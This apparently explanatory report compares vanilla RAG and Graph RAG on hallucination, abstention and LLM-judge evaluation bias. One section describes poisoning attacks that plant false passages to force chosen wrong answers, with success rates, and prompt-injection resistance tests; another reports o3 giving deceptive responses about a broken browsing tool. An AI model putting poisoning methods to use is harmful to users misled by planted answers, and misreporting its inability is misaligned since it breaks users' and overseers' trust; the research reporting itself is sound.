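| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
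| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 4.8% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

With insufficient context, the models abstained at least half the time but still answered wrongly in 15–40% of cases. The counts are small (GPT-4o's 15.4% is eight questions), so the ranking of the models means little. The models are all from 2024.

Joren and colleagues repeated the analysis on about 1,450 questions from three standard benchmarks, using Gemini to label whether the context was sufficient. More than half of the questions from MuSiQue, a multi-hop benchmark, had insufficient context, even though the passages came with the benchmark. When the context was insufficient, models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially on multi-hop questions.

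The strongest models answered 35–62% of the questions correctly even when the context was insufficient. Some were yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time. In other cases, the text supplied some of the facts and the model filled in the rest. One question was who first voiced the character from the series that *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to. According to the passages, this is a video game and Walt Disney had voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model had to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.

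Retrieving enough information to answer a question didn't guarantee a right answer either. When it had that information, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 89.1% of questions from FreshQA (a set about changing facts), 83.4% from MuSiQue and 67.5% from HotpotQA. In some of the failures, the model had all the facts but combined them incorrectly or made an arithmetic mistake, which better retrieval wouldn't fix. It also wouldn't fix the failures where the source contradicted the reference answer, and in those the model may have been right.

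### Retrieval and willingness to abstain

Retrieval made the models in this study abstain less. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer 100% of questions without retrieval and 18.6% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. These figures appear to be for FreshQA, where a model without web access can reasonably decline to answer, and the purpose of giving it sources is mostly to let it answer more often.

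The models also answered when the sources didn't help. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. These figures are hard to compare because they probably don't cover the same questions. The first seems to include every question in the set, and the second only those for which retrieval failed, which may well be harder.

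Models sometimes answer correctly even when the context is insufficient, so abstaining in every such case would lose those correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the language model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. They fitted a simple statistical model that uses these two signals to predict whether an answer is correct, and the system withheld any answer that scored below a chosen threshold. With a higher threshold, the system gives fewer answers, but a larger share of them are correct.

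Adding the sufficiency label to the model's own confidence increased the share of answers that were right by up to about 10 percentage points, compared with using confidence alone to answer the same number of questions. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, the gain was over 5 points when the system answered about 70% of questions. If it answered 700 out of 1,000 questions, that would mean at least 35 fewer wrong answers. Gemma showed no gain on MuSiQue, perhaps because it got so few questions right.

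Joren and colleagues tried to train Mistral 7B, a small open model, to abstain by fine-tuning it on 2,000 examples, with a fifth of the answers replaced by "I don't know". On MuSiQue, the model's abstention rate instead fell from 11.8% to about 2%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%. The other four-fifths of the examples had definite answers, so the training may mainly have taught the model to answer.

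OpenAI had better results when it disabled tools such as web browsing during gpt-5-thinking's training and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. When OpenAI later gave models questions that required browsing and broke the browsing tool, it classed 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% of gpt-5-thinking's. The two models differ in other ways, but the result supports Kalai and colleagues' argument that developers have to reward abstention separately.

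Later models have improved further, though not steadily. The rate was 9.4% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 9.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar test with no search tool, in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

The wording of a prompt can greatly affect how often a model makes up an answer. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Thinking questions about images, but removed the images. Under strict format rules, such as an instruction to output only an integer, the model made up an answer 88.8% of the time, against 54% under looser rules. A RAG system told to return only a number could well have the same problem when the retrieved text doesn't contain that number, so its prompt should also allow it to say that the answer is missing.

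### Irrelevant passages

Irrelevant retrieved text may have nothing to do with the question, or it may be on the right subject and still not help, like the passage about Mara Lind's birthplace. The second kind should be more dangerous because it contains a plausible wrong answer, and similarity search tends to return that kind.

Joren and colleagues review several earlier experiments on distraction. In one, Shi and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant sentences to school math problems and found that models were easily distracted. Other researchers reduced the problem by training a model on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages. These studies are at least two years old, and their results are hard to combine because they defined "irrelevant" differently, and some only checked whether a passage contained the answer.

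The browsing results suggest that newer models are much better at handling the irrelevant text found on ordinary web pages. Most of the text on a typical page is irrelevant to any given question, yet only 1.0% of the claims in gpt-5-thinking's biographies had errors with browsing on. This result doesn't show how the model would perform if the search returned only misleading passages. Browsing models can also open another page when the first doesn't help, which a vanilla RAG system with one search can't do.

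If a system searches only once, its developer can retrieve fewer passages, rerank them, or have the system check whether they contain enough information before answering. Rashtchian and Juan recommend reranking and the sufficiency check. The system in Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* uses a sufficiency check to decide when to stop searching.

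### Passages that contradict stored knowledge

Sometimes the retrieved text contradicts what the model learned in training. The small model of Lewis and colleagues rarely recovered the right answer from memory when this happened. The studies that Augenstein reviewed found the opposite problem, in which models ignored the retrieved text.

When a model's memory and a retrieved passage disagree, the best policy is to follow whichever is more likely to be right for that kind of question. For example, a model that learned the old list of Vietnamese provinces should follow a 2026 passage, but one that learned the new list should give less weight to a 2024 passage. On SimpleQA, o3 was right 54% of the time from memory and 95.4% with browsing, so favoring the text there is clearly better on average. Favoring the text could be worse when the facts are well known and the sources are poor.

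Prior knowledge seems to help models avoid outdated answers, at least when the passages they are given conflict. When Phan and Nguyen supplied both old and new passages about the Vietnamese reform, models that had already learned of it gave fewer outdated answers than small models that hadn't. Models can therefore use what they learned in training to check the text. That knowledge can't help with anything that changed after training ended, so for those changes the model needs dates on the passages.

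A correct answer can also be marked wrong if its source conflicts with the benchmark's reference answer. Some of the wrong answers that Joren and colleagues counted came from sources that disagreed with the reference answer, much like ChatGPT agent's disagreements with the SimpleQA answers. As models become more accurate, such conflicts may account for a larger share of the answers still marked wrong.

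### Answers in a poor position

Models tend to miss facts in the middle of a long prompt more than those at the beginning or end, which researchers call the "lost in the middle" problem. Joren and colleagues list it among the known weaknesses of RAG, citing work by Liu, Lin and colleagues and by Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues. It can cause errors even when retrieval succeeds, and evidence recall doesn't detect them.

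Longer prompts also bring diminishing returns. Joren and colleagues found that raising the limit on retrieved text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly increased the share of questions with sufficient context, but raising it from 6,000 to 10,000 made almost no difference. The last 4,000 tokens therefore added few answers, but gave the model more text in which it could miss an answer.

Newer models seem to handle long prompts better. Gemini 2.5 Pro's perfect score on the small version of LIMIT is a good sign, but the 46 short documents in that test don't add up to a very long text, and they state each answer directly. A developer unsure how a model will handle a long prompt can put the highest-ranked passages at the beginning or end, or use fewer passages.

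### False passages

Retrieved text may be false because the source is outdated, its author made a mistake, or someone planted it. In studies of planted text, researchers choose a question and a false answer, add text to the collection, and count how often the system gives that answer.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) reports that its attack on vanilla RAG succeeded for 90% of targeted questions, using five planted texts per question in a collection of millions. The collection's size gave little protection because a retrieval system passes on only the few passages that best match the question. The researchers also tested several defenses and found none good enough. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that one planted text per question can be enough, and that its attacks did better than earlier ones.

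Gong and Wang (2025) found in *GraphRAG under Fire* that attacks designed for vanilla RAG were less effective against Graph RAG. According to *KEPo* (2026), one reason is that the text an attacker plants usually ends up in a small part of the graph that has no links to the rest and ranks low in searches.

This protection fails when attackers design the text for a graph. Gong and Wang's own attack succeeded up to 98% of the time on several variants of Graph RAG and needed less than 68% as much planted text as earlier methods. It also affected several questions at once, because different questions can depend on the same relation in the graph. *KEPo* reports that its attack beat existing ones on Graph RAG and also worked well on vanilla RAG.

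| Attack | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG* | Vanilla RAG | 90% of targeted answers changed |
| Earlier RAG attacks, tested by Gong and Wang | Graph RAG | Less effective than on vanilla RAG |
| Gong and Wang's attack | Graph RAG | Up to 98% success |

The 90% and 98% figures aren't directly comparable, because the second is the best result across several set-ups. They also don't measure how often people receive planted answers in practice. An attacker has to be able to add text to the collection, which is easy on the open web and hard in a company's contract archive. Access controls are therefore a sensible precaution, though they don't protect against honest mistakes in the documents.

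Newer models are much better at resisting a related attack called prompt injection, in which retrieved text contains instructions meant to take over the model. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of such attempts, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Outside testers, given 15 tries at each scenario, still got at least one attack through in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0%.

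That progress may not carry over to false statements. A model can learn to ignore instructions in a web page, but it still has to use at least some of the facts the page reports. If a planted passage states that Orla Finch was born in Bergen, it contains no instruction to ignore and looks like any other biography. To catch it, a system needs other evidence, such as a second source, a record of who added the passage or the model's own knowledge. Counting sources isn't enough if one person wrote several of them, and the model's knowledge of rare or private facts is usually too limited to reveal the error.

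### Errors removed, left and added

Accuracy can rise a lot while the number of wrong answers barely changes. Mistral 7B, which Joren and colleagues tested with and without retrieval before any fine-tuning, is a good example:

| Test | Retrieval | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | No | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% |
| MuSiQue | Yes | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| HotpotQA | No | 32.0% | 7.6% | 60.4% |
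| HotpotQA | Yes | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |

On MuSiQue, retrieval more than quadrupled the share of right answers, but most of that increase was matched by a drop in abstentions, and the share of wrong answers fell by only 4.2 percentage points. On HotpotQA, which includes easier questions, the share of wrong answers fell by 16.2 points.

Retrieval most reliably removes errors caused by a missing fact, especially when one passage states the answer. That explains o3's tenfold reduction in wrong answers on SimpleQA. Errors in combining facts, doing arithmetic and reading a long prompt mostly remain, and they make up a larger share of the errors once the search works well.

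Retrieval adds errors when a model answers from passages that don't settle the question, or repeats a passage that is false or outdated. Published totals usually don't show these errors separately. If 10 questions in 100 go from wrong to right and 4 go from right to wrong, the total shows only 6 fewer errors. Those 4 could matter most to a company choosing between a system that abstains and one that answers, because the system without retrieval handled them correctly and the one with retrieval may cite a source for its wrong answer.

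## Comparisons of vanilla RAG and Graph RAG by LLM judges

Corpus-wide questions, such as what the main themes of 3,000 news articles are, have no agreed correct answers. To test Graph RAG on them, researchers have mostly used an LLM judge, a language model that compares two answers and picks the better one. Graph RAG won the early comparisons by wide margins, but later work traced much of its lead to how the judging was set up. A judge that receives only the two answers also cannot check them against the sources.

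### The test that introduced Microsoft GraphRAG

Edge and colleagues compared Microsoft GraphRAG, their own system, with vanilla RAG on the podcast transcripts described earlier and on 1.7 million tokens of news articles. To avoid writing questions from the text itself, they gave a language model only a short description of each collection. The model generated five hypothetical users, five tasks for each user and five questions for each task, for a total of 125 questions per collection. For example, a journalist studying how tech leaders view regulation might ask how podcast guests perceive the effect of privacy laws on technology.

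The researchers tested global search at four levels of community summaries, along with a method without a graph that followed the same procedure but worked through all the original passages instead of summaries. For each pair of answers, the judge named a winner or a tie on one criterion at a time, and every comparison was repeated five times. Comprehensiveness meant covering all aspects of the question in detail, diversity meant offering varied perspectives, and empowerment meant helping the reader make informed judgments. The table gives win rates against vanilla RAG, with a tie counted as half a win.

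| Criterion | Collection | Global search | Same procedure, no graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Podcasts | 72–79% | 83% |
| Comprehensiveness | News | 72–79% | 80% |
| Diversity | Podcasts | 75–81% | 82% |
| Diversity | News | 62–71% | 67% |
| Empowerment | Podcasts | 43–51% | 58% |
| Empowerment | News | 43–51% | 53% |

Vanilla RAG gave the most direct answers, as Edge and colleagues had expected, because a long and varied answer is rarely concise.

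The method without a graph did about as well against vanilla RAG as global search did, so most of the advantage seems to come from going through the whole collection. In direct comparisons with that method, answers from community summaries were judged more comprehensive at most 57% of the time on the podcasts and 64% on the news. The graph's clearer benefit was reducing the amount of text to process, since answers based on the short top-level summaries still beat vanilla RAG on comprehensiveness and diversity.

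A later version of the paper added a check that didn't depend on the judge's ratings, using software to split each answer into simple factual claims and count them. Vanilla RAG's answers averaged 25 claims on the news and 27 on the podcasts, compared with 32–34 for global search and 31–33 for the method without a graph. The differences between global search and the method without a graph were not statistically significant. The judge rated one answer clearly better on comprehensiveness in only a third of all comparisons, and in 78% of those, that answer also contained more claims.

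So the judge's preference for global search did reflect more content, but nobody checked whether the claims were true. An answer with 32 claims, six of them false, would score higher on this count than one with 26 true claims, and could easily win the judge's vote. The judge's prompt contained the question and the two answers but none of the source text. The answering model was also allowed to add general knowledge, so some of the extra detail may not have come from the collection. Edge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing how often the systems make things up would strengthen their analysis.

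One question was which public figures the entertainment articles mention repeatedly. Vanilla RAG named a few, including Taylor Swift and Britney Spears, while Microsoft GraphRAG named many more from film, sports and gaming. The judge preferred the longer list on every criterion except directness. Counting the mentions would have shown which list was right, but the judge had no way to count them.

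An answer's breadth sometimes affects whether it is true. If a system reads ten of 5,000 customer letters and presents their contents as the main complaints, the overall answer may be false even if every detail is accurate. Edge and colleagues suggest that their system could reduce this kind of error. That's plausible, but their experiment doesn't measure it.

### Tests by other developers

In *LightRAG*, Guo, Xia and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test of their own system, using four collections drawn from textbooks and 125 generated questions for each. GPT-4o-mini was the judge and had to pick an overall winner, with no ties.

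| Collection | Size in tokens | LightRAG's win rate over vanilla RAG | LightRAG's win rate over Microsoft GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 5.1 million | 84.8% | 52.8% |
| Computer science | 2.3 million | 61.2% | 52.0% |
| Agriculture | 2.0 million | 67.6% | 54.8% |
| Mixed | 0.6 million | 60.0% | 49.6% |

The lead over vanilla RAG is large, especially on the legal texts, but the lead over Microsoft GraphRAG could easily be due to chance, since two equally good systems would often split 125 questions 55% to 45%.

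Guo and colleagues also left the original passages out of the prompt, so the answering model had only LightRAG's generated descriptions. The win rate over vanilla RAG rose to 74.4% on agriculture, fell to 55.6% on the mixed collection and barely changed on the other two. They conclude that the descriptions capture the key information. Another possibility is that a judge comparing two answers doesn't detect when one departs from its sources.

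In November 2024, Microsoft tested LazyGraphRAG, the version that writes no summaries in advance, on 5,590 news articles and 100 generated questions, half about specific details and half about the whole corpus. On its lowest budget, LazyGraphRAG cost the same per question as vanilla RAG and beat every rival except global search on corpus-wide questions. With a larger budget, at 4% of global search's cost per question, it beat every rival on both kinds of question.

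In June 2025, Microsoft's *BenchmarkQED* described a larger test, in which GPT-4.1 judged answers to 200 generated questions about 1,397 health news articles. The criteria this time included relevance, meaning whether an answer addresses the specific question. LazyGraphRAG won all 96 comparisons, all but one by a statistically significant margin. These comparisons apparently covered three configurations, eight rival methods and four classes of question. The rivals included vanilla RAG, LightRAG, RAPTOR and Microsoft's own earlier search methods. LazyGraphRAG also had higher win rates than a version of vanilla RAG with a million-token context window, which could hold most of the collection, though its lead on relevance wasn't significant for one class of detailed questions.

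Each developer's system came out ahead in its own test. LightRAG narrowly beat Microsoft GraphRAG in its developers' test but lost to LazyGraphRAG in Microsoft's. This can happen without cheating, because developers know how to tune their own system and they choose the questions and criteria. Microsoft took more care over the judging than most, balancing the order of answers, running six trials per question and allowing ties. But it doesn't mention controlling for length, and in the example answers it published in 2024, LazyGraphRAG's is much longer than vanilla RAG's.

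### Questions the documents can't answer

*How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found problems with both the questions and the judging in these comparisons.

One study generated questions about the first Harry Potter novel with a method it attributes to earlier Graph RAG papers, which gives a model only the opening and closing parts of the text. One question was "What quantitative methods can predict box office success from dataset analysis?", which can't be answered from the novel. More than half of the questions centered on minor characters from the beginning of the book, such as Mr. Dursley. Forty people who knew the story rated how well a sample of the questions could be answered from the text, and their ratings averaged 2.92 out of 5.

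The right response to the box office question is to abstain. But a judge scoring answers on comprehensiveness and varied perspectives will probably prefer an essay on forecasting methods, so this kind of test can reward the behavior that RAG is supposed to prevent.

Zeng and colleagues instead sampled entities, relationships and larger pieces of a knowledge graph, and had a model write questions from these and the matching source text. People rated the questions 4.40 for answerability. Drawing questions from a graph could introduce its own bias by favoring systems that search one. The questions are also more detailed than the corpus-wide ones that Edge and colleagues wanted to test.

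### Order, length and repetition

Zeng and colleagues tested the LLM judge by having it compare answers from two runs of LightRAG on the same questions. A fair judge should have found the two sets about equal, but this one favored whichever answer came first. Swapping the order shifted the win rates by over 30 percentage points.

Length mattered even more. After correction for order, an answer only 25 tokens longer than its rival, in answers averaging about 200 tokens, could produce a gap of over 50 points in win rate. Adding meaningless words sometimes helped an answer win. Results also varied between runs. In five runs comparing vanilla RAG with a graph system on the same questions, each system won twice and one run was a tie.

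These effects can add up. In a single pass, the judge preferred one set of LightRAG's answers to another by 90% to 10% when the preferred set was longer and always came first. Four other judge models made the same kind of mistake.

The length effect probably inflated the earlier results. In Edge and colleagues' test, global search's answers contained roughly 20–35% more claims than vanilla RAG's, so they were presumably longer. Nobody knows how much of the judge's preference was due to the extra content rather than the length.

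It is less clear that answer order inflated LightRAG's published results. Zeng and colleagues say the original evaluation always put LightRAG's answer first, while Guo and colleagues say they alternated the order. The published win rates support Guo and colleagues' account, since they are all multiples of 0.4%, as expected from 250 judgments, or two for each of the 125 questions.

The order of the answers still affects newer judges. In a study of RAG for public opinion data, *WARP* (2026) found a bias toward the first answer in all five models it tested as judges. It counted a comparison as a tie if the judge's preference changed with the order, which produced ties in 46% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4 and 63–71% for DeepSeek v3.2. Some of those pairs may have been about equal. Han and colleagues also found that reversing the order could change the verdict between vanilla RAG and Graph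 RAG.

The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts a win only if the judge prefers the same answer both times. It also uses the same model to write both answers, because models tend to prefer text from their own family.

### What remained after correction

Zeng and colleagues then built a stricter procedure. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders and scored each answer from 0 to 5 on several criteria. Equal totals counted as a tie. If one answer was shorter, the system that wrote it had to write a longer version. They repeated the whole comparison 25 times.

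LightRAG beat vanilla RAG 72% to 28% under the old procedure, but vanilla RAG was slightly ahead under the new one. On the agriculture collection, LightRAG won 39% of comparisons with vanilla RAG under the new procedure, with many ties, down from about two-thirds in the original LightRAG paper.

Fast GraphRAG, an open-source system from CircleMind (unrelated to Microsoft's FastGraphRAG), did best overall, followed by Microsoft GraphRAG, vanilla RAG and LightRAG. Zeng and colleagues measured the gap between two systems by subtracting one's share of wins from the other's. LightRAG trailed Fast GraphRAG by 21 points and Microsoft GraphRAG by 11, but every other gap was below 8 points, including those two systems' leads over vanilla RAG. Microsoft GraphRAG used about 326,000 tokens per question, compared with about 4,200 for vanilla RAG.

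Some of Graph RAG's advantages remained. On the one collection with detailed results, all three graph systems were more comprehensive than vanilla RAG, even LightRAG. Vanilla RAG did much worse on questions about large parts of the graph than on those about single entities or relationships. The graph systems' advantage generally grew with the size of the collection. This fits what Edge and colleagues found, on a smaller scale.

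Matching answer lengths may also overcorrect. If a graph search finds more relevant material, a longer answer is a real benefit. Requiring the other system to write as much hides that benefit and could lead it to pad its answer with unsupported statements. The questions also changed along with the judging, so the disappearance of LightRAG's 44-point lead can't be attributed to judge bias alone. Still, the lead was not strong evidence, since it disappeared under a reasonable alternative procedure.

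### Retrieved passages and cited passages

What is measured can reverse a result even without an LLM judge. In *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability*, Akarsu, Büyükçolak and colleagues (2026) tested systems on 200 questions from MuSiQue, the multi-hop benchmark, and on aerospace software requirements, where each requirement can derive from others and engineers must be able to trace the links.

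Their graph system, which isn't Microsoft's, finds eight passages by similarity, follows links for up to two steps and puts as many as 15 passages in the prompt. Most of these passages were irrelevant, with a context precision of 0.12–0.23. But the answering model cited only three to five passages per answer, and the precision of those citations was 0.48–0.65. The model therefore left out much of the irrelevant material, at least from its citations.

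Akarsu and Özdemir (2026), in *Universal Pathologies, Conditional Consequences*, reach a much less favorable conclusion about Graph RAG, evidently from the same experiments. The numbers of runs, the evidence recall and many other figures are identical, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Akarsu and Özdemir treated every retrieved passage as if the answer had cited it, so they report the 0.12–0.23 range as citation precision and describe the model as citing everything it receives.

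The table shows how much this matters. The scores are F1, here combining the precision and recall of passages instead of words.

| Questions | Vanilla RAG, retrieved passages | Graph RAG, retrieved passages | Vanilla RAG, cited passages | Graph RAG, cited passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements, one link | 0.454 | 0.224 | 0.757 | 0.751 |
| Requirements, two links | 0.548 | 0.308 | 0.712 | 0.720 |
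| Requirements, three or more | 0.037 | 0.071 | 0.089 | 0.172 |
| MuSiQue, two facts | 0.439 | 0.358 | 0.742 | 0.841 |
| MuSiQue, three facts | 0.340 | 0.375 | 0.415 | 0.632 |
| MuSiQue, four facts | 0.256 | 0.342 | 0.277 | 0.463 |

On requirements with one or two links, Graph RAG looks far worse than vanilla RAG when judged by the passages it retrieves, and about equal when judged by the passages it cites. The cited passages are the better measure for someone who reads the answer and checks its sources. The retrieved passages still matter because they affect cost, and because irrelevant text can influence an answer that doesn't cite it.

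The MuSiQue graph initially gave Graph RAG an unfair advantage, because its links connected only passages that the benchmark marks as necessary. When the researchers added links between irrelevant passages, Graph RAG still beat vanilla RAG by 0.08–0.16. The results on the requirements are harder to interpret because it is unclear where the requirements came from. Akarsu and Özdemir describe them as real company documents that GPT-5.4 rewrote to remove confidential details, while the other paper describes them as text that GPT-5.4 generated from a hand-written outline. If they are synthetic, the results may not carry over to real projects.

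### How stable judged faithfulness is

LLM judges can also assess faithfulness, which comes closer to measuring hallucination in the sense of unsupported statements. Akarsu, Büyükçolak and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 decide whether each of 300 answers was faithful, yes or no. They then measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

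Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When the researchers repeated the test with another embedding model, GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict on 59% of items. Chance alone would produce about 52.5%, so kappa was only 0.137.

The new embedding model changed the retrieved passages and answers for 94% of the items, so GPT-5.4 was mostly judging different answers, and many of the changed verdicts may have been correct. The low kappa shows that a faithfulness score can depend heavily on the embedding model, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from judging errors.

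Repeating the test on identical inputs gives a clearer picture:

| What changed | Judge | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, same day | GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Nothing, eleven weeks later | GPT-5.4 | 56% | 0.14 |
| Nothing, eleven weeks later | GPT-4.1 | 48–51% | −0.05 to 0 |

GPT-5.4's verdicts were fairly consistent within the same day. Eleven weeks later, both judges were much more lenient, and GPT-4.1's verdicts matched its earlier ones no more than chance would predict. The cause is unclear, because the paper lists fixed versions of both models.

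The two judges also disagreed. On MuSiQue, GPT-4.1 rated 88% of answers faithful and GPT-5.4 only 47%. A difference between two papers' faithfulness scores could therefore come from the judge or the date instead of the retrieval system.

Judging both systems' answers together, with the same model on the same day, should give more reliable results than scoring each system separately, because a judge that becomes more lenient over time would affect both answers. *Aligning LLMs for the Classroom with Knowledge-Based Retrieval* (2025) compared answers in pairs and found that Microsoft GraphRAG's global search had the highest win rates for faithfulness on questions about sections and themes. This result could still change with a different judge.

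## Comparisons of vanilla RAG and Graph RAG against reference answers

When a question has a known answer, researchers can count how often each method gets it right instead of asking a judge which answer seems better. In these tests, vanilla RAG did about as well as the best Graph RAG methods on single-fact questions, and some Graph RAG methods did better on multi-hop ones. Most of the differences were small. The largest was on questions the documents couldn't answer, where Microsoft GraphRAG's global search made up answers far more often than vanilla RAG did.

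### Single facts and joined facts

Han and colleagues compared vanilla RAG with six versions of Graph RAG. Every method used the same passage length, OpenAI embedding model and answering models, which were Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters. They saved what each method retrieved and ran the same answering program on all of it, so differences in the scores should come from retrieval.

To test single facts, they used Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and had each system search only the document that belonged to the question. To test joined facts, they picked 1,000 hard questions from HotpotQA that connect two facts through a shared entity. The table gives F1 scores.

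| Method | Natural Questions, 8B | Natural Questions, 70B | HotpotQA, 8B | HotpotQA, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RAG | 64.8 | 68.2 | 60.0 | 63.9 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 61.0 | 64.0 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local search | 63.0 | 65.4 | 61.7 | 64.6 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, global search | 54.5 | 55.1 | 45.2 | 47.0 |
| RAPTOR | 60.0 | 60.6 | 61.3 | 63.8 |
| Triples and their source text | 50.3 | 53.9 | 42.6 | 48.8 |
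| Triples only | 34.3 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 30.7 |

Vanilla RAG scored highest on Natural Questions with both models. On HotpotQA, HippoRAG 2 beat vanilla RAG by 3 points with the small model but by only 1 point with the larger one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Global search did badly on both tests, presumably because broad summaries leave out the details needed to answer these questions. Triples did worst because extraction had missed many of the answers.

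Graph RAG's advantage on questions that combine facts didn't extend to NovelQA, a set of questions about long English novels. On its multi-hop questions, the 8B model got 47.3% right with vanilla RAG, 47.8% with HippoRAG 2 and 47.0% with local search. Vanilla RAG scored higher than both on the full test.

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework*, rebuilt 12 graph methods from shared components and tested them with Llama 3 8B. They counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer. On PopQA, a set of simple factual questions, vanilla RAG got 60.8%, the original HippoRAG 59.9% and local search 45.5%. On MuSiQue, the multi-hop benchmark, they got 17.2%, 17.0% and 12.5%. RAPTOR beat all three on both tests, with 62.5% and 24.1%, but it doesn't build a knowledge graph, so its scores aren't evidence that building one helps.

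### Questions about the news

MultiHop-RAG has four types of questions about news articles, 2,556 in total. Inference questions ask for an entity that several articles describe. Comparison questions usually have the answer "yes" or "no", and temporal questions have answers such as "before" or "after". Questions of the fourth type can't be answered from the articles, so the system should reply that it has insufficient information. The table gives accuracy with the 8B model.

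| Method | Inference | Comparison | Temporal | Unanswerable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RAG | 92.2% | 57.6% | 30.7% | 96.0% | 67.0% |
| Vanilla RAG, as much text as local search | 95.3% | 59.8% | 36.7% | 89.0% | 69.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 91.5% | 58.4% | 49.9% | 85.7% | 70.3% |
| RAPTOR | 91.9% | 55.3% | 45.3% | 90.0% | 68.8% |
| Local search | 86.9% | 60.6% | 50.6% | 80.1% | 69.0% |
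| Global search | 89.3% | 64.0% | 53.3% | 19.3% | 64.4% |
| Triples only | 55.8% | 22.6% | 18.7% | 98.7% | 41.2% |

Local search beat vanilla RAG by 2 points overall, but it put an average of 9,770 retrieved tokens in the prompt, compared with 3,631 for vanilla RAG. When Han and colleagues gave vanilla RAG enough extra passages to match, the lead disappeared. With the 70B model, the two methods scored 71.0% and 71.2%.

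Local search kept a clear lead only on temporal questions, and some of that lead could come from answering more often. A system that guesses between "before" and "after" should be right about half the time. Vanilla RAG scored well below that, at 30.7%, which suggests that it often declined to answer, and the scores count an abstention as wrong.

On comparison questions, the gap was under 1 point once the amount of text was equal. This is consistent with *Anchored Confabulation* (2026), which found on a different multi-hop test that Graph RAG helped with questions linked by a shared entity but not with comparisons. If someone asks which of two films came out first, an ordinary search can find each date separately.

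### Questions the documents can't answer

In this comparison, the unanswerable questions are the most direct measure of hallucination in the sense of unsupported statements. The percentages are consistent with a total of 301 such questions, which would mean the 8B model made up 12 answers with vanilla RAG, 60 with local search and 243 with global search.

With the larger model, local search almost closed the gap with vanilla RAG, handling 88.7% of these questions correctly against 91.4%. Global search did even worse than before, at 14.0%. A likely reason is that a high-level summary covers many subjects in little detail, so the model can find something related to almost any question but little to show that the particular fact is missing.

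Triples alone scored 98.7% because a model that rarely receives the answer will often say that it has insufficient information, which is sometimes correct. On HotpotQA, the retrieved triples contained the answer for only 39.2% of questions, compared with 88.6% for vanilla RAG's passages. A system that replied "insufficient information" to every question in MultiHop-RAG would score 100% on the unanswerable questions and about 12% overall.

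For example, one HotpotQA question is about the end date of the civil war in which the Bolsheviks defeated Alexander Kerensky. The model abstained when given triples. It answered 1923 with vanilla RAG, from a passage about minor fighting that continued into that year. Microsoft GraphRAG provided a description of the Russian Civil War that contained the reference answer, October 1922.

Vanilla RAG's 96.0% means more, because the same system also got 92.2% of inference questions right. But its caution didn't survive attempts to improve the search. With the 8B model, the share of unanswerable questions that it handled correctly changed as follows:

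- 96.0% with ten passages;
- 89.0% with as much text as local search;
- 83.7% with ten passages that a reranker had chosen from 20;
- 71.8% when the system searched repeatedly;
- 50.2% when the prompt also included the material from local search.

The reranker didn't add passages, so prompt length can't be the whole explanation. Passages that look more relevant also seem to make the model more likely to answer. Reranking raised vanilla RAG's temporal score from 30.7% to 49.6% as well, which again suggests the model was answering questions it had previously declined.

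Graph RAG can abstain well when it is required to base its answers on evidence. *PAGE-RAG* (2026) describes a graph system with this requirement that correctly refused all 24 unanswerable questions about two book-length texts. Without the requirement, the system refused only 4, although its apparent accuracy on answers rose. The sample is tiny, but the difference is too large to be chance.

Some benchmarks also penalize a justified abstention. Another HotpotQA question asks which British first-generation jet bomber flew in the South West Pacific in World War II. The reference answer is the English Electric Canberra, and the model gave that answer with both triples and Microsoft GraphRAG. But according to text from Microsoft GraphRAG, the Canberra was manufactured in the 1950s, so it can't have flown in that war. The question seems to mix up a squadron's wartime service with the jets it flew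 later. With vanilla RAG, the model replied "Insufficient Information". The benchmark counts this reply as a failure, and Han and colleagues present it as one.

### Choosing a method or combining both

On MultiHop-RAG, the 8B model answered 13.6% of questions correctly only with local search and 11.6% only with vanilla RAG. Always choosing the right method for each question would therefore give much better results than using either alone.

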